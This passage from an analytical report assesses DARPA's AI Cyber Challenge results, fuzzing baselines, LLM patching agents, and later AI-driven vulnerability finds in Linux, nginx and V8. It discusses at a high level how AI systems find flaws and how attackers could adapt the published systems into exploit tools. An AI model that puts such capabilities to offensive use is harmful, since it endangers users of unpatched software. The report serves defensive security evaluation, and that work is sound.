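DARPA announced in August 2025 that the seven systems had together found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reported. DARPA later raised these figures to 86% and 68% because the organisers had corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, the number that Zhang and colleagues also use. The systems' totals of 54 flaws found and 43 patched did not change. DARPA still describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified, which is a mistake because 43 is 80% of 54.

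A flaw counted as found if any of the seven systems found it. RoboDuck's 34 accurate PoVs, some of them for zero-days, cover at most 54% of the planted flaws. DARPA compares the combined results with those of the 2024 semifinal, where teams found 37% of flaws and patched 25%. Better AI is one possible reason for the rise, but the teams also had far larger budgets and could submit patches without a PoV.

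Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, not counting the flaws they never patched. DARPA also gave an average cost of about $152 per "competition task", a term it does not define. This cannot mean one team's spending on one of the 48 scored tasks, because all seven teams together would then have spent about $51,000, while Team Atlanta alone spent about $103,000, going by Trail of Bits' figure for its cost per point. RoboDuck spent about $660 per scored task. Without a definition, DARPA's comparison of the $152 with bug bounties, which can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars, means little.

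DARPA reported 18 zero-days, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches. According to CyberScoop, all the patches were for Java projects. Zhang and colleagues count 25 zero-days in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues explain the difference. The organisers kept updating the data they gave the researchers, so the later count may include flaws that nobody had confirmed by August 2025. Nobody knows how many real flaws the projects contained, so neither count can be converted into a success rate.

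### Fuzzing without AI

Older methods could have found some of the same flaws without LLMs. To see which ones, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing, in which several copies of a fuzzer share useful inputs. They fuzzed only the harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, three times each, with 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours per run. They counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it.

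Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java harnesses often needed input in a strict format, such as XML, and came with poorer sample files. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which slows a fuzzer down.

The competing systems found 22 flaws that this test missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta mode, where a system can use the code change to work out roughly where to look. Some flaws lay behind a check that random inputs almost never pass, such as a text pattern or a layer of compression. An LLM can read the check and write an input that satisfies it. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug also used directed fuzzing, an older technique for steering a fuzzer towards chosen code, but it found no delta-mode flaws that the other teams missed.

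Both the fuzzer and the competing systems missed the same seven flaws. Two were in the data-transfer program curl, and triggering them required several steps of encryption or similar arithmetic, where an LLM's small errors add up. Several others were in the PDF library PDFBox, where one easily triggered hang kept stopping the fuzzer before it reached deeper bugs.

These results are consistent with LLMs adding something fuzzing lacked, especially in Java and on code changes, but they do not measure how much. A longer fuzzing run or better sample files might have found more bugs, and nobody has rerun the finalists' systems with their LLMs switched off. The researchers estimate that a system that reliably applied just their simple fuzzing and patching tools would have finished in the top three. If so, RoboDuck's third place depended less on finding difficult bugs than its design might suggest.

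### Simple patching agents

The researchers tested patching with two general agents, MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from Team Atlanta's system that searches the code and proposes a fix, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the teams could have used in the final. The researchers gave each agent a working PoV and the crash report for every flaw, and allowed up to three patches in each of three runs. Automatic checks tested whether the patched program built, no longer crashed on the PoV and passed its functional tests. Two experts then read the patches that passed.

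| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Correct on human review | Wrong on human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 31 | 26 (46%) |
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 33 | 20 (38%) |

The agents fixed 90% and 84% of the flaws according to the automatic checks, but human review cut this to about half. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by putting a fixed limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. A patch to the image library libavif stopped the crash but gave edge pixels the wrong colours. Another patch introduced a memory leak. The LLM calls cost $222 for MultiRetrieval and $120 for Claude Code, and checking each agent's patches took a person a week.

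The competing systems patched 16 flaws that neither agent fixed correctly, but failed on nine that at least one agent fixed. Zhang and colleagues put the error rate of the more accurate systems at 16% to 21%, well below the agents' rates. The comparison is not quite fair, because the systems' rates come from the competition's scoring, which counted surplus patches as errors but relied on automatic tests to catch bad ones. Those tests were stricter than the study's because they used every team's PoVs. Even so, some of the 43 flaws that DARPA counts as patched might not pass expert review.

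Both agents also worked in a laboratory, where they did not have to find the flaw, share machines with dozens of other jobs or decide whether two crashes had the same cause. Those problems hurt RoboDuck's accuracy and may have stopped it partway through the final. The study's authors come largely from Team Atlanta, two other rival teams and Kudu Dynamics, the contractor that ran the competition for DARPA. A gift from Team Atlanta helped pay for the work, and both the fuzzing setup and MultiRetrieval came from that team. These ties are a reason for someone else to repeat the counts, though they do not make the counts wrong.

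Newer models still have this problem. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws from real software in 2026. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates, and many of their patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. The flaws were complicated, and in some trials the researchers deliberately gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, so the success rate for everyday bugs is probably higher.

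### What the final left untested

Every system in the final received the source code, a working build and at least one harness. The organisers excluded five other tasks from scoring because their projects had no harness. Zhang and colleagues list writing harnesses and handling arbitrary build systems as work for future competitions. An attacker often has only the compiled program or a connection to a server that runs it.

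The final also required no exploitation beyond a crash, so systems did not have to get past a modern operating system's protections or avoid detection. Nor did anyone have to persuade a project's maintainers to accept a patch or users to install it.

### Who gains from automated bug-finding

DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge". All seven teams agreed to publish their systems so that anyone who maintains software can use them. According to CyberScoop, Carney hoped developers would run such systems while writing code, which would let them fix flaws before release. The strong results in delta mode support this hope, since developers would want the system to check each new change.

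The published systems are awkward to adopt in practice. They ran on large clusters of rented machines with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, but Zhang and colleagues note that small open-source projects need something that runs cheaply on one computer.

Attackers can download the same code and leave out the part that writes patches. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others could adapt these designs to produce working attacks. They respond that the systems also repair flaws, and that tools such as OSS-Fuzz rely on the same assumption that defenders who search first will fix a flaw before anyone exploits it.

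That bet depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, said at the award ceremony that patching a vulnerability takes 491 days on average in health care, against 60 to 90 days in most other industries. Cutting the time to write a patch to 45 minutes barely shortens such a delay. Publishing the patch also shows attackers where the bug was, so users need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, call the patch a "roadmap" to the flaw on every machine that has not yet installed it.

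Mistakes also affect the two sides differently. An attacker can usually try again after a failed exploit, but a defender who accepts a bad patch may believe the flaw is gone. However, attackers must also turn a crash into control of a live system. Reports from 2026 show how much of that work skilled people with AI tools can now do.

### Xint Code and the Copy Fail flaw

Theori now sells an AI security-testing platform called Xint, which includes a source-code analyser, Xint Code. The company traces it to the AIxCC competition. Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026), a company press release, states that Xint competed in AIxCC, although Theori entered RoboDuck. It is unclear how much of RoboDuck's code remains in the product, but some of the thinking does. Xint wrote in November 2026 that models working in a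 loop with tools get stuck going over the same code, much as Theori had warned in 2025. The platform also goes beyond RoboDuck by testing live web applications and, since September 2026, compiled programs without their source code.

Its best-known find is Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. It lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Theori (2026) said that Xint Code identified the flaw in one hour, but other accounts give more credit to a person. Infosecurity Magazine credits the discovery to Theori's Taeyang Lee, who used the tool, and Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* says the flaw was found "in part" with it. Antiy's *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration* treats the case as a model of a researcher and an AI platform working together. Copy Fail is therefore strong evidence that such tools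 help experts, but weaker evidence of what they can do alone.

Lee reported the flaw on 23 March 2026, and the kernel's developers committed a fix nine days later, on 1 April. Theori disclosed the flaw publicly four weeks after that, on 29 April, when some major Linux distributions had not yet sent the fix to their users, according to Tenable. By 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had added it to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting, according to Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · "Copy Fail"* (2026).

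### Theori's claims about speed and cost

In September 2026 Xint announced that DARPA had chosen it to study the security of messaging apps used across the US military. As part of its proposal, Xint scanned the Android version of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and reported three bugs that made it crash. The company says the scan took one hour and that Signal fixed the bugs in version 8.11. It does not claim that the bugs let Xint read anyone's messages. The award funds research that has not yet produced results, so it is better evidence of DARPA's confidence in the company than of the product's performance.

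Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* concerns a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The company tested seven generally available models on the flaw, which was not in their training data. An early attempt with the best model then available ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding the flaw. Xint says a model found it for $43 in July 2026, and by September a model could find it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

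The trend is plausible, but one flaw cannot establish its size. Xint chose a bug that it already knew was there, and the $4.24 covers only a successful search, not searches of code that contains no bugs. The company sells protection against the threat it describes. It also gives inconsistent dates for the failed attempt, May in one place and "eight months ago" in another. Another security vendor, Quantro Security, reported a similarly low median of $2.83 in computing costs to produce a verified proof of concept in July 2026. Forkast points out that this is not the cost of a real attack.

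### The nginx flaws of November 2026

Theori's most striking result since the final is a set of flaws it reported in nginx, which handles traffic for roughly a third of all websites. *Disclosing an Internet Breaker* (Leano, 2026) gives the company's account. In September, two Xint researchers using their own AI setup found a flaw that let an attacker run code on an nginx server without logging in. The company built what they had learned into its product. A colleague then ran the product on about 50,000 lines of nginx without further guidance, and in 90 minutes it reported four more critical flaws.

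Outside evidence supports much of this. F5, the company that maintains nginx, credited Xint on all five flaws. Arghire (2026), in *F5 Patches Critical NGINX2Root Flaws as PoC Exploits Go Public*, counts them among 22 flaws that F5 patched in November. The 90 minutes and the lack of guidance are Xint's own claims. A person chose which part of nginx to scan, and the new feature drew on a flaw that people had just found in the same program, so the target was not wholly unfamiliar.

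Accounts differ on how quickly the scan led to working exploits. *It's NGINX's turn to cause vulnpocalypse headaches* (Otto, 2026) reports one within ten minutes. Leano says an LLM produced a proof of concept for each flaw in under ten minutes, and Xint's researchers built working exploits over the next few days. Either way, this team moved quickly from a crash to a working attack, a step that AIxCC left out. Its members are among the world's best at such work, and less skilled attackers would probably need longer.

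Ohfeld and Schwartz (2026), in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in NGINX*, write that five teams, including Xint and their own at the security company Wiz, independently found two of the flaws. One had been in nginx since 2015. Otto describes some of these teams as working together, so there may have been fewer than five separate discoveries. Still, when several groups find an old bug within weeks of one another, an attacker with similar tools could plausibly find it too. Wiz made the same point and linked the overlap to AI's growing skill at tracing such flaws.

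Fixing the vulnerabilities took much longer than finding them. Xint says it found them on 11 October, and it reported them on 16 October through HackerOne, a service that passes bug reports to companies. The reports reached nginx's developers on 27 October, and fixes came out around 18 November, more than five weeks after the discovery. Xint surveyed almost 12 million nginx servers at that point and found that 98.9% were running affected versions, although some may have had the vulnerable features switched off or already been patched separately.

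### More findings than fixes

By late 2026, the main difficulty was confirming and repairing software flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability-finding, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The company's scans of important software had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. RoboDuck had faced the same imbalance on a smaller scale, but used models to sort the candidates.

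Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source software. Many come from Project Glasswing, which has given selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model since April 2026 to find them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported in November that developers had fixed only 217 of the flaws, despite thousands of reports. The count comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck found 37,966 entries in the ledger, of which Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 entries and just 15 fixes.

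Most of the 37,966 entries are candidates that nobody has reviewed, so dividing 217 by that total, which gives 0.6%, does not show the share of reported flaws that developers fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that VulnCheck misreads Anthropic's figures in this way in part of its criticism. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. The slow growth in fixes since September is harder to dismiss, though it may partly reflect delays in updating the ledger.

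Maintainers also have to deal with wrong or unimportant reports. VulnCheck says the free scanning service that Anthropic launched for open-source projects in October shifts the work of checking onto maintainers. Curl's developers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck attributes 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic but knows of only two that attackers have exploited, so the growing number of known flaws has not so far led to a matching number of attacks.

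Theori's position has also shifted. RoboDuck wrote and submitted its patches without human review, as the competition required. In August 2026, Xint wrote that LLMs "uncover more bugs than teams can patch" and argued that security engineers should stay involved in repairs rather than leave them to machines.
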